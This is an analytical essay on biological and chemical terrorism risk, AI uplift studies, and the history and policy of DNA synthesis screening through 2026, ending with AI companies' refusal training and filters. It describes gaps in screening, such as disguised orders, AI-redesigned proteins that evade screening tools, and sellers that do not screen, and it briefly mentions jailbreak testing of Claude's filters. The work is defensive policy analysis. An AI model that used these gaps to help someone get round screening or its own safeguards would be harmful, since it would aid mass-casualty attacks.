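Ackerman and Jacome's *WMD Terrorism* (2018) counts 517 cases between 1990 and 2016 in which private groups or individuals sought or tried to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. About 400 involved chemicals and 107 biological agents. Over the same years, the Global Terrorism Database recorded more than 100,000 terrorist attacks of all kinds. None of the 517 cases was unequivocally an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. The count includes abandoned plots and minor poisonings, and it omits undiscovered attempts.

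Revill sorts the reasons a group might adopt or reject a chemical or biological weapon into six clusters: the weapon's advantage over others, its complexity, its fit with the group's ideology, the group's organisation, the weapon's visibility, and the group's surroundings, such as whether there is anywhere to test a weapon unobserved. Visibility matters because people copy what they have seen work. Norms most obviously affect ideological fit, but they also affect the weapon's advantage over others, because disgusting a group's own supporters is a serious drawback. Revill concludes that a sophisticated weapon with enormous effects is possible but unlikely, and that crude chemical attacks are a real prospect in Europe.

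Fear of losing supporters explains much of the restraint of older terrorist groups. In *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1996), Brad Roberts asked whether Aum had broken a taboo and answered "yes and no". Groups such as the Irish Republican Army and the Palestine Liberation Organization wanted a seat at the negotiating table, so they needed enough violence to get noticed but not so much that they lost their legitimacy. Roberts thought such groups would still avoid chemical and biological weapons after Aum's attack in Tokyo. But he thought the taboo might not matter at all to people who want to cripple a hated enemy or take revenge, because they make no such calculation.

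Nationalist groups also had land and people of their own that an enemy could retaliate against. Bale and Ackerman similarly expect the least restraint from transnational networks with no territory to lose, isolated cults that answer only to their leaders, and believers who think that destroying the present world will bring a better one.

Moral restraint is harder to find in the record, because a group that holds back for moral reasons looks much like one protecting its reputation. The most suggestive evidence is a case that Bale and Ackerman admit they find hard to explain. Left-wing groups in 1970s Europe wanted to provoke governments into repression, hoping to turn the public against the state. A chemical attack would probably have provoked repression, but the groups avoided such weapons. They may have been unable to carry out a chemical attack, expected the public to side with the state,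 or thought it wrong.

Islamist militants have argued about mass killing in religious terms, which suggests that some of them needed convincing. Osama bin Laden said in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. In 2003 the Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd wrote a ruling that allowed their use against Americans in retaliation for Muslim deaths, and al-Qaeda's magazine *Inspire* later quoted scholars who approved of poisoning an enemy's water. Revill finds the scholarship weak because some of these texts are about throwing snakes and scorpions. He contrasts it with words attributed to the first caliph, who told his soldiers to defeat their enemies "by bravery and never by poison". In 2007 Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, whose earlier books had guided al-Qaeda, condemned the killing of civilians. His sincerity is doubtful because he wrote from an Egyptian prison, but Ayman al-Zawahiri,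 whose 1999 memo had urged work on these weapons, thought it necessary to answer him with a book.

Some militants have acted on such objections. In Algeria, members of the Armed Islamic Group were so appalled by its massacres that they left and founded a rival organisation. The Islamic State used chemical weapons in Syria and Iraq, but Revill notes that it was slow to claim these attacks while eagerly publicising other atrocities. So the taboo seems to have had some influence even on a group known for shocking people.

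A taboo can also make a weapon more attractive to a group that wants above all to terrify people. Bale and Ackerman argue that a chemical or biological attack that killed a few dozen people would probably frighten the public more than a bomb that killed hundreds.

The simplest explanation for the rarity of these attacks may be that guns and bombs are good enough. GovAI cites inflation-adjusted estimates that Aum spent about 60 million dollars on weapons of mass destruction, while al-Qaeda spent about 900,000 dollars on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. Revill notes that Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 with a bomb and guns, wrote in his manifesto that using anthrax would require extensive practical knowledge and very advanced equipment. This explanation fits almost every kind of attacker except one who wants to kill hundreds of thousands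 of people. Bale and Ackerman think such a person would almost certainly be drawn to nuclear or biological weapons, because no other weapons could kill that many.

Moral restraint probably explains why so few people consider mass murder at all. It explains much less about why people who already kill civilians choose bombs over germs. They seem to do so more because bombs are cheap and the alternatives are difficult.

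### The argument from hands-on skill

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks difficulty is the main barrier. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* she separates explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which they acquire by doing the work. Some tacit knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it. Some belongs to a team, and some is part of how an organisation runs, so no single person has all of it.

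Her main example is a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, which had to produce an anthrax weapon that another institute had designed. The staff had samples and full written instructions, yet the job took five years. They could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the original institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years of experiments. The Stepnogorsk staff were professionals with state support, whereas a lone novice with a chatbot would have only written instructions and couldn't tell when the chatbot was wrong.

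She adds that studies of AI usually look only at the first stage, designing or making an agent, which is still far from a weapon. Each later stage needs different skills and can ruin the work done before it. She therefore favours measures that disrupt a programme over time, such as export controls and inspections, over starting with regulation of each new technology. She wants evidence on what scientists can really do with AI before governments regulate it.

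If she is right, the rarity of past attacks is weak evidence about norms, because it may only reflect how hard biological weapons are to build. Only people who had the skill and held back can show whether something besides difficulty restrained them, and nobody agrees on how many there are. GovAI estimates that about 89,000 people in the world could make a virus such as influenza and get past the practical obstacles outside a laboratory. If so, nearly all of them have chosen not to. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would presumably put the number of people able to produce a working weapon alone much lower, perhaps at zero.

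Her argument is weaker for crude attacks. A nurse ran the Rajneeshee attack, which made 751 people ill, and Ackerman and Jacome judge that the simplest chemical attacks need no more than a school education. Millions of people have had that much skill, yet only a few hundred cases are known. The scarcity of crude attacks therefore suggests that people are unwilling or prefer other weapons, but the absence of catastrophic ones may only show that they are very hard to carry out.

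Other researchers think she overrates tacit knowledge. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on it as a barrier create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the difficult chemistry needed for an explosive, and argue that AI systems can put into words much of what such a project requires. Unlike an explosive, a living agent can die or change during the work, so the example applies imperfectly to biological weapons, but it does show how much a determined amateur can learn alone.

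Jasper Götting of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has another objection. His team wrote a test of practical laboratory problems for virologists, and in 2025 an OpenAI model outscored 94 percent of the experts who took it. He told Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit because no human can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience. A machine can hold that many facts. But solving a problem on paper does not require the manual skill that laboratory work does.

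### What the trials and the developers found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of hands-on skill so far. The trial compared 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, with and without access to chatbots whose safety filters were off. The novices worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no teacher, on tasks modelled on making a virus.

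Only four people with chatbots and five without finished the core tasks, so the results are consistent with chatbots more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that a chatbot made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The chatbot users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they learned to grow cells about six days sooner.

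The chatbots gave good step-by-step instructions for routine work but often made errors when a task required design. Over the weeks, their users came to think less of them, while the people without chatbots became more confident that one would have helped.

All this fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that instructions alone do not get a novice very far. But five beginners finished the core tasks in eight weeks with only the internet for guidance, and on a strict reading of her argument, almost none should have. They had a good laboratory and a harmless virus, though, and did not have to hide from anyone or turn the result into a weapon.

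The trial is also out of date, because it ended in August 2025 and several generations of stronger models have followed. In an entirely computer-based experiment in 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with AI answered biology questions about four times as accurately as novices without it. No published trial has measured how much the models of late 2026 help novices in a real laboratory.

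Developers have become more worried about their models since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described their added safeguards. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating its Claude Opus 5.5 model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, according to the model's system card (the safety assessment published with it). In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that the company's tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. A company's decision to treat a model as past a threshold is a precaution and does not show that a novice could build a weapon with the model.

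Most of the experts Transformer interviewed in February 2026 worried more about trained people than about beginners. A resentful virologist already has the laboratory skill and may need only a plan, or help in a neighbouring field. No trial has tested how much AI helps experienced scientists in a real laboratory.

### How much intent a norm would have to remove

A simple calculation with invented numbers can illustrate how much stronger norms would need to be if more people were able to attack. Suppose 10,000 people in the world could carry out a mass-casualty biological attack, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of trying in any given year. That would mean an average of 0.1 attempts a year, or one a decade.

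If AI multiplies the number of capable people by a hundred, to a million, and their willingness doesn't change, the expected number of attempts rises to ten a year. To bring that back to one a decade, a norm would have to remove 99 percent of the existing intent, reducing each person's annual chance of trying to one in ten million. Halving the intent to commit mass murder would be a remarkable success, but it would still leave five attempts a year.

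| AI multiplies capable people by | Capable people (invented) | Expected attempts a year if intent stays the same | Intent a norm must remove to keep attempts level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1 | 90% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 100 | 99.9% |

For any multiplier *k*, a norm must remove a share of 1 − 1/*k*, however rare attempts are today. Because the factors multiply, suppliers and AI companies can lighten this burden a good deal by refusing requests. If they refused often enough to hold the multiplier to ten, the norm would have to remove 90 percent.

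The calculation assumes that the newly capable people are as willing to attack as those who were capable before. They might be less willing, since a person who has never studied disease may never think of using it as a weapon, or more willing, because they have not spent years in a profession that teaches restraint and expels people who behave badly.

GovAI's model of lone attackers who cause an epidemic has the same structure, but uses estimates instead of invented numbers. It multiplies the number of people who could make a virus by the share who would try in a year and by the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic. If future AI systems could teach laboratory skills and help plan an attack, the number of capable people in the model would rise elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only about sevenfold, from 0.15 percent to 1.05 percent,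 because the model assumes that most of the added people are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. To cancel the increase, a norm would have to reduce the share who would try by about 86 percent.

These estimates are very uncertain. The 1.05 percent figure could be as low as 0.15 percent or as high as about 13 percent, and the experts and forecasters who reviewed the model gave a somewhat lower central estimate of 0.6 percent. The least certain input is probably intent. GovAI puts the chance that a capable biologist with a doctorate would attempt an attack in a given year at about three in ten million. Nobody could observe such a rate directly or tell whether a campaign had lowered it.

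### What criminology says about individuals

Research on ordinary crime gives some idea of whether norms or punishments could remove that much intent. Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of studies in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught discourages crime much more reliably than the severity of the punishment. Making long sentences longer seems to deter little additional crime. Police also appear to prevent more crime by being present where someone might commit it than by making arrests afterwards. In 2012 a National Research Council committee that Nagin chaired found that the existing studies could not show whether the death penalty affects murder rates.

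The certainty of being caught was low in all three attacks. Oregon's health officials closed their inquiry without finding a crime, Aum stayed free for nine months after Matsumoto, and the FBI took years to settle on Ivins. By Nagin's account, heavier penalties for biological weapons would have done little to deter any of these attackers, while a better chance of quick detection might have. But his evidence comes mostly from offences such as theft and drunk driving, whose perpetrators generally hope to return to their normal lives afterwards.

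Per-Olof Wikström, a criminologist at Cambridge, asks whether a person considers the crime in the first place. In his situational action theory, people's own moral rules and the rules of the place they are in determine which actions they see as options. Only someone who sees a crime as an option weighs the risk of getting caught or struggles with temptation. Wikström, Andromachi Tseloni and Dimitris Karlis (2011) tested this on several hundred teenagers in the English city of Peterborough. Most obeyed the law because they did not see breaking it as an option, and fear of the consequences mattered mainly to those more inclined to offend.

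The teenagers committed offences such as shoplifting and vandalism, so the study provides no direct evidence about mass murder. If the theory also holds there, the people who still intend to kill are those who have different moral rules or live among people who do, as Hayashi did in Aum. Professional training might change such rules more than a public campaign would, but only for those who go through it, and AI could give many people without that training the ability to carry out an attack.

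The theory also suggests that a chatbot might help make an attack thinkable by discussing it as one choice among several, or do the opposite by treating the idea as out of the question. Nobody has tested either effect for violence on this scale.

The difficulty of making a virus may now protect people most by slowing attackers down. The forecasters GovAI surveyed thought that few science graduates could make a virus, and that about 85 percent of those who succeeded would have worked at it for at least six months. In that time an attacker may lose heart or fall out with an accomplice, a relative may notice, or a supplier may ask what an order is for. An AI system that cut the work to a few weeks would leave much less time for any of this to happen.

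## DNA sellers: from voluntary screening to proposed law, 2004 to 2026

Companies that make DNA are among the suppliers who might ask what an order is for. A customer sends one of them a gene's sequence in a text file and receives the DNA by post. Laboratories use the service every day for work on vaccines, enzymes and medical tests. In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook showed that it could also be dangerous by building a working poliovirus from published sequence data and mail-order DNA, without a sample of the virus. One of the scientists, Eckard Wimmer, called the study a warning that terrorists might do the same, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

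Synthesis screening means checking DNA orders before shipping them. Software first compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous germs and toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist reviews the order and accepts it, rejects it or asks the customer for more information. The company also checks whether the customer and their institution exist, whether either is on a sanctions list, and whether the stated purpose makes sense. Companies need both checks because an order for part of a dangerous virus may be legitimate if it comes from a virologist at a public health institute, but probably isn't if it comes from a stranger giving a home address.

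The case for focusing on DNA sellers is that an AI system can produce only text and designs, which somebody still has to turn into material. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes the ordering of DNA as the key point at which a supplier can stop misuse. But some attackers, such as the Rajneeshees and Bruce Ivins, had lawful access to bacteria and would not have needed to order a gene. Screening matters most against newcomers with no access to a laboratory's collection.

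### How the companies came to agree

In June 2004 the Harvard geneticist George Church circulated one of the first proposals to check every DNA order. He also wanted licences for synthesis machines and their ingredients, and a clearing house that would look for related orders at other companies and alert the police. Companies adopted order checks long before governments took up his other ideas.

Fear of bad legislation helped persuade DNA sellers to cooperate on security. In December 2004 Congress made it a crime, punishable by at least 25 years in prison, to make the smallpox virus without permission. The law defined the virus so loosely that it arguably covered the harmless one used in the vaccine, and DNA manufacturers worried that an innocent order could make them accomplices to a serious felony. In June 2006 a *Guardian* reporter, using an invented company name and a London home address,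 bought a tiny and deliberately harmless piece of the smallpox genome. That summer seven companies formed a consortium, which worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious customers. Its founders wanted to prevent misuse and to lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

A 2009 dispute over screening tested how much the companies cared about each other's opinion. A group of German firms was finishing a code of conduct that required a human expert to examine any worrying match. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt in Germany and DNA2.0 in the United States, announced a faster and cheaper alternative, in which software would check orders against a fixed list without expert review. Critics called it weaker than what many firms already did, and by September the two companies had withdrawn it. In November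 they joined Blue Heron Biotech, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol required human review.

No law had forced GeneArt and DNA2.0 to back down. They belonged to a small industry whose members knew each other and shared a reputation, as the physicists and flu researchers did. The IGSC protocol also requires members to check customers' names against national watch lists, keep records for eight years and refuse orders they can't justify. Since 2017 members have promised to sell DNA from regulated germs only to genuine laboratories.

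The consortium has long estimated that its members hold about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity for making whole genes. That figure leaves out much of the trade in shorter pieces of DNA. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the rest may screen without advertising it. Many operate in poorer countries whose governments have never considered screening.

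### What members pay and others save

A member of the consortium pays for software, for specialists to examine matches, and for the time it takes to question customers. DNA has become much cheaper but experts have not, and manufacturers told the US government in 2020 that screening made up a much larger share of their costs than before. Members also lose sales. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs the manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, writes that a company that skips screening may win an order that a careful one delays or refuses, and predicts that "someone will eventually decide that the money matters more."

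Crippa and colleagues found the same pattern in cross-border bribery, but a contract won through bribery harms the losing bidder, whereas a single careless DNA sale could harm the whole industry. After a disaster, customers and legislators would probably not distinguish between members and non-members, so the least careful competitor could destroy the protection that careful firms pay for.

An example with invented numbers shows how much that competitor matters. Suppose companies with 80 percent of all sales screen perfectly and the rest don't screen at all. A careless buyer picks one seller at random, weighted by sales, and gives up if refused. Screening stops this buyer 80 percent of the time. A more stubborn buyer tries again after each refusal, and a third finds out in advance who doesn't screen.

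| Buyer | Chance of success if 80% of the market screens | If 95% screens | If 100% screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries one seller at random | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| Tries up to five | 67% | 23% | 0% |
| Tries up to ten | 89% | 40% | 0% |
| Finds a seller that does not screen | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Raising coverage from 80 to 95 percent does much to stop the first two buyers but nothing to stop the last. Since a person planning a mass killing has more reason than most buyers to search for a seller that does not screen, the table suggests that partial screening protects mainly against impulsive or ignorant buyers.

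If sellers reported refused orders, and each refusal had an even chance of bringing the police before the next attempt, a buyer who kept trying at random in the 80 percent market would succeed only about a third of the time, instead of almost always. An unreported refusal only delays the buyer a little. But Epstein and colleagues observe that companies find it hard to report customers, who expect confidentiality and may be doing secret commercial research.

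The funder Sentinel Bio has set goals that reflect both problems. By 2030 it wants more than 80 percent of providers to screen orders and customers, and it wants enough secrecy about their practices that an attacker can't easily tell which ones might let an order through (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The second goal conflicts with how governments have chosen to promote screening. If researchers must buy from approved suppliers, someone has to publish a list of them, and anyone, including an attacker, can see which suppliers are missing from it.

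### Testing the screeners

Independent tests have found weaknesses even at companies that do screen. In 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 companies had been willing to fill orders for disguised DNA related to a regulated virus. Twelve of the 38 belonged to the IGSC. The consortium called the study misleading because the companies knew the orders came from well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). That is a reasonable defence of the customer check, since these customers were legitimate researchers, but it is less reassuring about an insider, who would also have a respected employer and a plausible purpose.

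Screening software mostly looks for resemblance to known threats, and AI tools can redesign dangerous proteins to resemble them less. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that some existing screening tools had failed to recognise AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. The team included members from the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies and from several screening organisations. After the team helped write a patch, the software flagged 97 percent of the dangerous sequences in a second trial.

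Those figures come from computer tests. Nobody made the proteins, so the study can't show how many of the redesigned ones would have worked, including among the 3 percent that the repaired software missed. Encouragingly, the team told the software's developers privately and gave them time to fix the fault. It sent the sensitive details to a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, which decides who may see them. No such arrangement existed for the bird flu papers in 2012.

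Monrad and colleagues say that AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, may make many of today's screening methods inadequate without further repairs. They also say that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough because of new laboratory techniques. They allow that screening might one day become so weak that they would spend their money elsewhere.

### From guidance to a condition of funding

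In 2006 a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the government require common screening standards and allow federal money to be spent only on DNA from companies that met them. That idea took almost twenty years to become policy, and nobody planned proper enforcement until later.

The Department of Health and Human Services first issued voluntary guidance in 2010, advising sellers to look for matches to germs and toxins that the law already controlled, because nobody could then reliably define the danger of other sequences. A 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organisation, found that most companies were following the guidance. The department's second version, in 2023, also covered RNA and shorter pieces of DNA, and extended the advice to laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let laboratories print their own DNA.

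Later that month President Biden ordered federal agencies to turn the advice into a condition of their grants. The resulting framework, published in 2024, required scientists with federal funding to buy only from companies that declared they were screening, but it did not require anyone to check the declarations. The framework was due to take effect on 26 April 2025, and on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days.

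They missed the deadline by 15 months. Meanwhile, researchers disagreed about which rules applied, and some thought the 2023 guidance had also been withdrawn. As late as October 2026, Ram told lawyers in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) that a stricter stage of the 2024 framework would begin on 13 October and that the promised instructions for it had not appeared. Epstein and colleagues had already described that framework as rescinded. This disagreement among specialists must have made it hard for small companies to comply.

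The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check every order of 50 or more letters with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, confirm who their customers are, and keep records for at least eight years. The software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't approved, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST sets.

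The policy also has penalties, which the 2024 framework largely lacked. An institution that breaks the rules may lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives colleagues and purchasing departments a reason to notice odd orders, so the policy affects some of the people who know a potential attacker, as well as sellers. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

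Specialists welcomed the policy with reservations, according to a *Science* report summarised in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but criticised some of its terms as vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it does not cover benchtop machines already in use, that it applies only in the United States, and that people can alter germs without ordering DNA. She would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparations.

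The policy's largest gap is privately funded work. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 percent of American research on human pathogens is done without federal funding. A lone attacker would almost certainly be outside the policy too. The policy would reach such a buyer only if suppliers found it simpler to screen everyone than to run separate systems for grant holders and other customers. Many suppliers may, but a company that sells only to private customers has no such reason to screen everyone.

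### Companies that ask for a law

Two bills in Congress would close the gap. Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act on 29 January 2026, according to Bergeson and Hutton's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would direct the Commerce Department to require all sellers to screen orders and customers. It provides for audits and for civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It would also support ways for companies to spot connected orders without revealing their customers' secrets, which was part of Church's idea in 2004. House members introduced their own bill, H.R. 10197, on 31 August, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as waiting in the Energy and Commerce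 Committee. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and NTI is already asking the next Congress to combine them.

The industry's most visible request for such a law was an open letter to legislators on 4 June 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, along with Meta's chief AI officer. So did the chief executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, and James Diggans, who chairs the IGSC's board. The chief technology officer of ATUM also signed. ATUM is the new name of DNA2.0, which had once proposed the cheaper check without human experts. The published list includes no executive of GenScript or Integrated DNA Technologies, two of the consortium's founders.

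The signatories asked for compulsory screening and record-keeping. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), they wanted records so that investigators could trace a threat to its source even if no single order had looked suspicious. They added that "awareness of traceability itself deters misuse." Screening works by denial, while records work through the threat of punishment, an approach that gets some support from Nagin's finding on the certainty of being caught.

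The signatories called the evidence on present dangers from AI "genuinely mixed" and said that nobody needed a particular view of AI to support screening, which may explain why Sayash Kapoor, a well-known sceptic of claims about AI's powers, also signed. The AI executives gave up little by signing, because the duty would fall on another industry and a law on DNA orders would make it easier to argue that an AI company's own safeguards needn't be perfect. The DNA executives' signatures are more telling because they were asking for rules that would bind themselves.

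Their request makes competitive sense, because a company that already screens would pay little more under a compulsory rule, while rivals that don't would have to start paying. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) notes that many leading American firms already meet the standards in the Senate bill. This self-interest doesn't make the request insincere, and it may make it more durable, because the companies will still want the law after public alarm has faded. Other firms that follow a costly norm are likely to ask for a prohibition too when customers can easily switch to firms that don't follow it, and when one firm's failure would damage them all.

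In 2021 Maryland legislators proposed to certify DNA sellers and fine uncertified ones up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council opposed the bill, partly because it wanted one federal rule instead of a patchwork of state ones. The sponsors withdrew it. Five years later Gammack also complained about a patchwork, but praised a Californian bill for acting first. A company gives up nothing by preferring federal rules while Congress passes none, so the coming year will show how hard the signatories are willing to lobby.

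### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

| Place | Measure | Whom it would bind | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers who want their business | Issued; full force in October 2027 |
| United States | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Sellers, whoever funds the customer | Before Congress, not passed |
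| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary | In use |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | All businesses selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU | Under negotiation; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private sellers | Stalled |

The British guidance resembles the American advice of 2023, with a few additions, such as having customers update their details every 18 months. The European proposal of December 2025 goes furthest, since member states would audit companies according to risk and could fine them up to 5 percent of annual worldwide revenue. New Zealand's bill would also mandate screening, but it is mainly about genetic modification, and disputes over that subject have held it up. The screening provisions seem to have had no comparable opposition.

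Mehta and Hopkins think that American rules could achieve much of what a treaty would. Buyers in the United States account for about 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign companies would have to screen to sell to American buyers. They estimate that American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. China has a large market and no national rule, but some of its major manufacturers, including BGI and Tsingke Biotech, already belong to the IGSC.

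This argument is stronger for companies that export than for those that sell only at home. The foreign firms that would adopt screening to reach American customers are mostly large and have reputations to protect. The seller that most worries a biosecurity official may be a small firm with local customers, which American purchasing rules would not affect. In the example with invented numbers, market access would raise worldwide coverage from 80 percent towards 95 percent, and the last row of the table would stay the same.

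### Cost, definitions and capture

Companies already pay for screening, so the objection about cost mostly concerns small firms and researchers. Two free tools, SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism, have made the software cheaper. SecureDNA, which grew out of a project at MIT, compares encrypted orders with an encrypted database, so customers' orders stay private and nobody can use the database as a guide to dangerous sequences. The Common Mechanism is an open-source program from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Neither tool replaces the specialist who must decide what to do about a match, and universities' biosafety officers will have extra work under the new policy.

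Defining a dangerous sequence is a harder problem. The law lists dangerous germs, but only some parts of a germ do harm, and many harmless organisms share genes with them. A National Academies study concluded in 2010 that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence alone whether it would help cause disease. The 2023 guidance nevertheless asked sellers to look beyond the official lists for sequences that contribute to disease, and several commenters found the definition ambiguous. According to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, companies drew up their own lists separately, so one might fill an order that another had refused.

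Vague rules do the most harm where penalties are heavy. A cautious company facing a $750,000 fine may refuse a legitimate vaccine researcher, and a less cautious one may argue afterwards that the wording was unclear. The November policy makes NIST responsible for maintaining one list and one method for deciding, which is the right remedy if NIST gets the money and can update the list as fast as biology changes. NIST also needs to keep part of the list confidential, because a complete public catalogue of the most dangerous sequences would help attackers. But companies and courts find it difficult to apply a standard they can't read.

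The last objection is that large firms want regulation because they can afford it. Mehta and Hopkins acknowledge this danger of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. They suggest public standards and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that small manufacturers could buy screening they can't build themselves. But this would give American screening firms their own interest in the rules, since they provide nearly all the existing services and Mehta and Hopkins recommend tax incentives and export credits to help them sell abroad.

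Some regulatory capture is probably tolerable, since driving a few careless sellers out of business would be part of the purpose of compulsory screening. The more serious danger is that Congress writes into law a screening method that later stops working. Monrad and colleagues can move their grants if screening loses its value, but certified companies that have paid for verified software would have strong reason to defend the old requirement. NTI therefore wants the Commerce Department to review its rules every two years and NIST to test the software against AI-designed sequences. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* describe screening as a stopgap while the government works out a broader system.

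## AI companies as gatekeepers, 2022 to 2026

DNA sellers took about twenty years to get from the first proposals for screening to rules with real penalties. The large AI companies made refusing to help with weapons their normal practice in about three years, before any law required it. Their job is harder in one respect, because a DNA company compares an order with a list of dangerous sequences, while a chatbot company has to judge questions in everyday language from hundreds of millions of people. Nearly all the people who ask about germs do so because they are students, patients or scientists.

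### How refusal became normal

AI companies began with rules for users. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2023 it prohibited customers from using its models to develop weapons. Its main competitors adopted similar rules. These rules let a company close an account, but only after someone notices a violation.

Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A language model first learns from a very large amount of text, including text about disease and poison. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers and rewards the responses that reviewers prefer, so refusals become more likely if reviewers prefer them to dangerous answers. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked more than fifty outside experts to look for dangerous answers and used their findings in this later training. Refusals learned this way are strong tendencies rather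 than fixed rules, and determined users have often got round them.

Companies therefore added filters, separate programs that check the question and the answer and can stop the exchange. In early 2025 Anthropic tested its filters with 10,000 machine-written attempts to trick Claude. Training alone blocked 14 percent of them, and adding the filters raised that to more than 95 percent. The filters increased computing use by about 24 percent and stopped an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary users' requests. Anthropic switched on filters of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and later versions of the filters needed much less computing power.

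Biologists bear most of the remaining burden. The Semafor column *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* complains that Anthropic's Fable model sends users to a weaker one even for simple biology questions. Companies have responded with vetted access, in which biologists prove who they are and where they work and the company loosens the filters on their accounts, much as a DNA seller will send a regulated sequence to a genuine laboratory.

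Published safety frameworks tie these measures together. Each one describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company promises to have in place before releasing such a model. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The idea spread quickly, in part because these companies hire from the same small pool of people, and former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, including Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. In 2025 the evaluation group METR listed twelve companies that had published one, and neither Mistral nor Zhipu was among them.

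Scientists who build protein-design software made a separate pledge in March 2024. Their programs propose new proteins for medicines and industry. Most cannot refuse requests, because the user enters a shape or a sequence without giving a reason. More than 90 scientists signed at first, including David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize that year for protein design, and the number later passed 170. They promised to assess the risks of their tools before releasing them, to report worrying research, and to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. The pledge has no penalties, but the promise about DNA is easy to check and rewards sellers who pay for screening. The signatories judged that the benefits of current tools far outweighed the dangers, and most of the tools are still free to download.

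### What the law now requires

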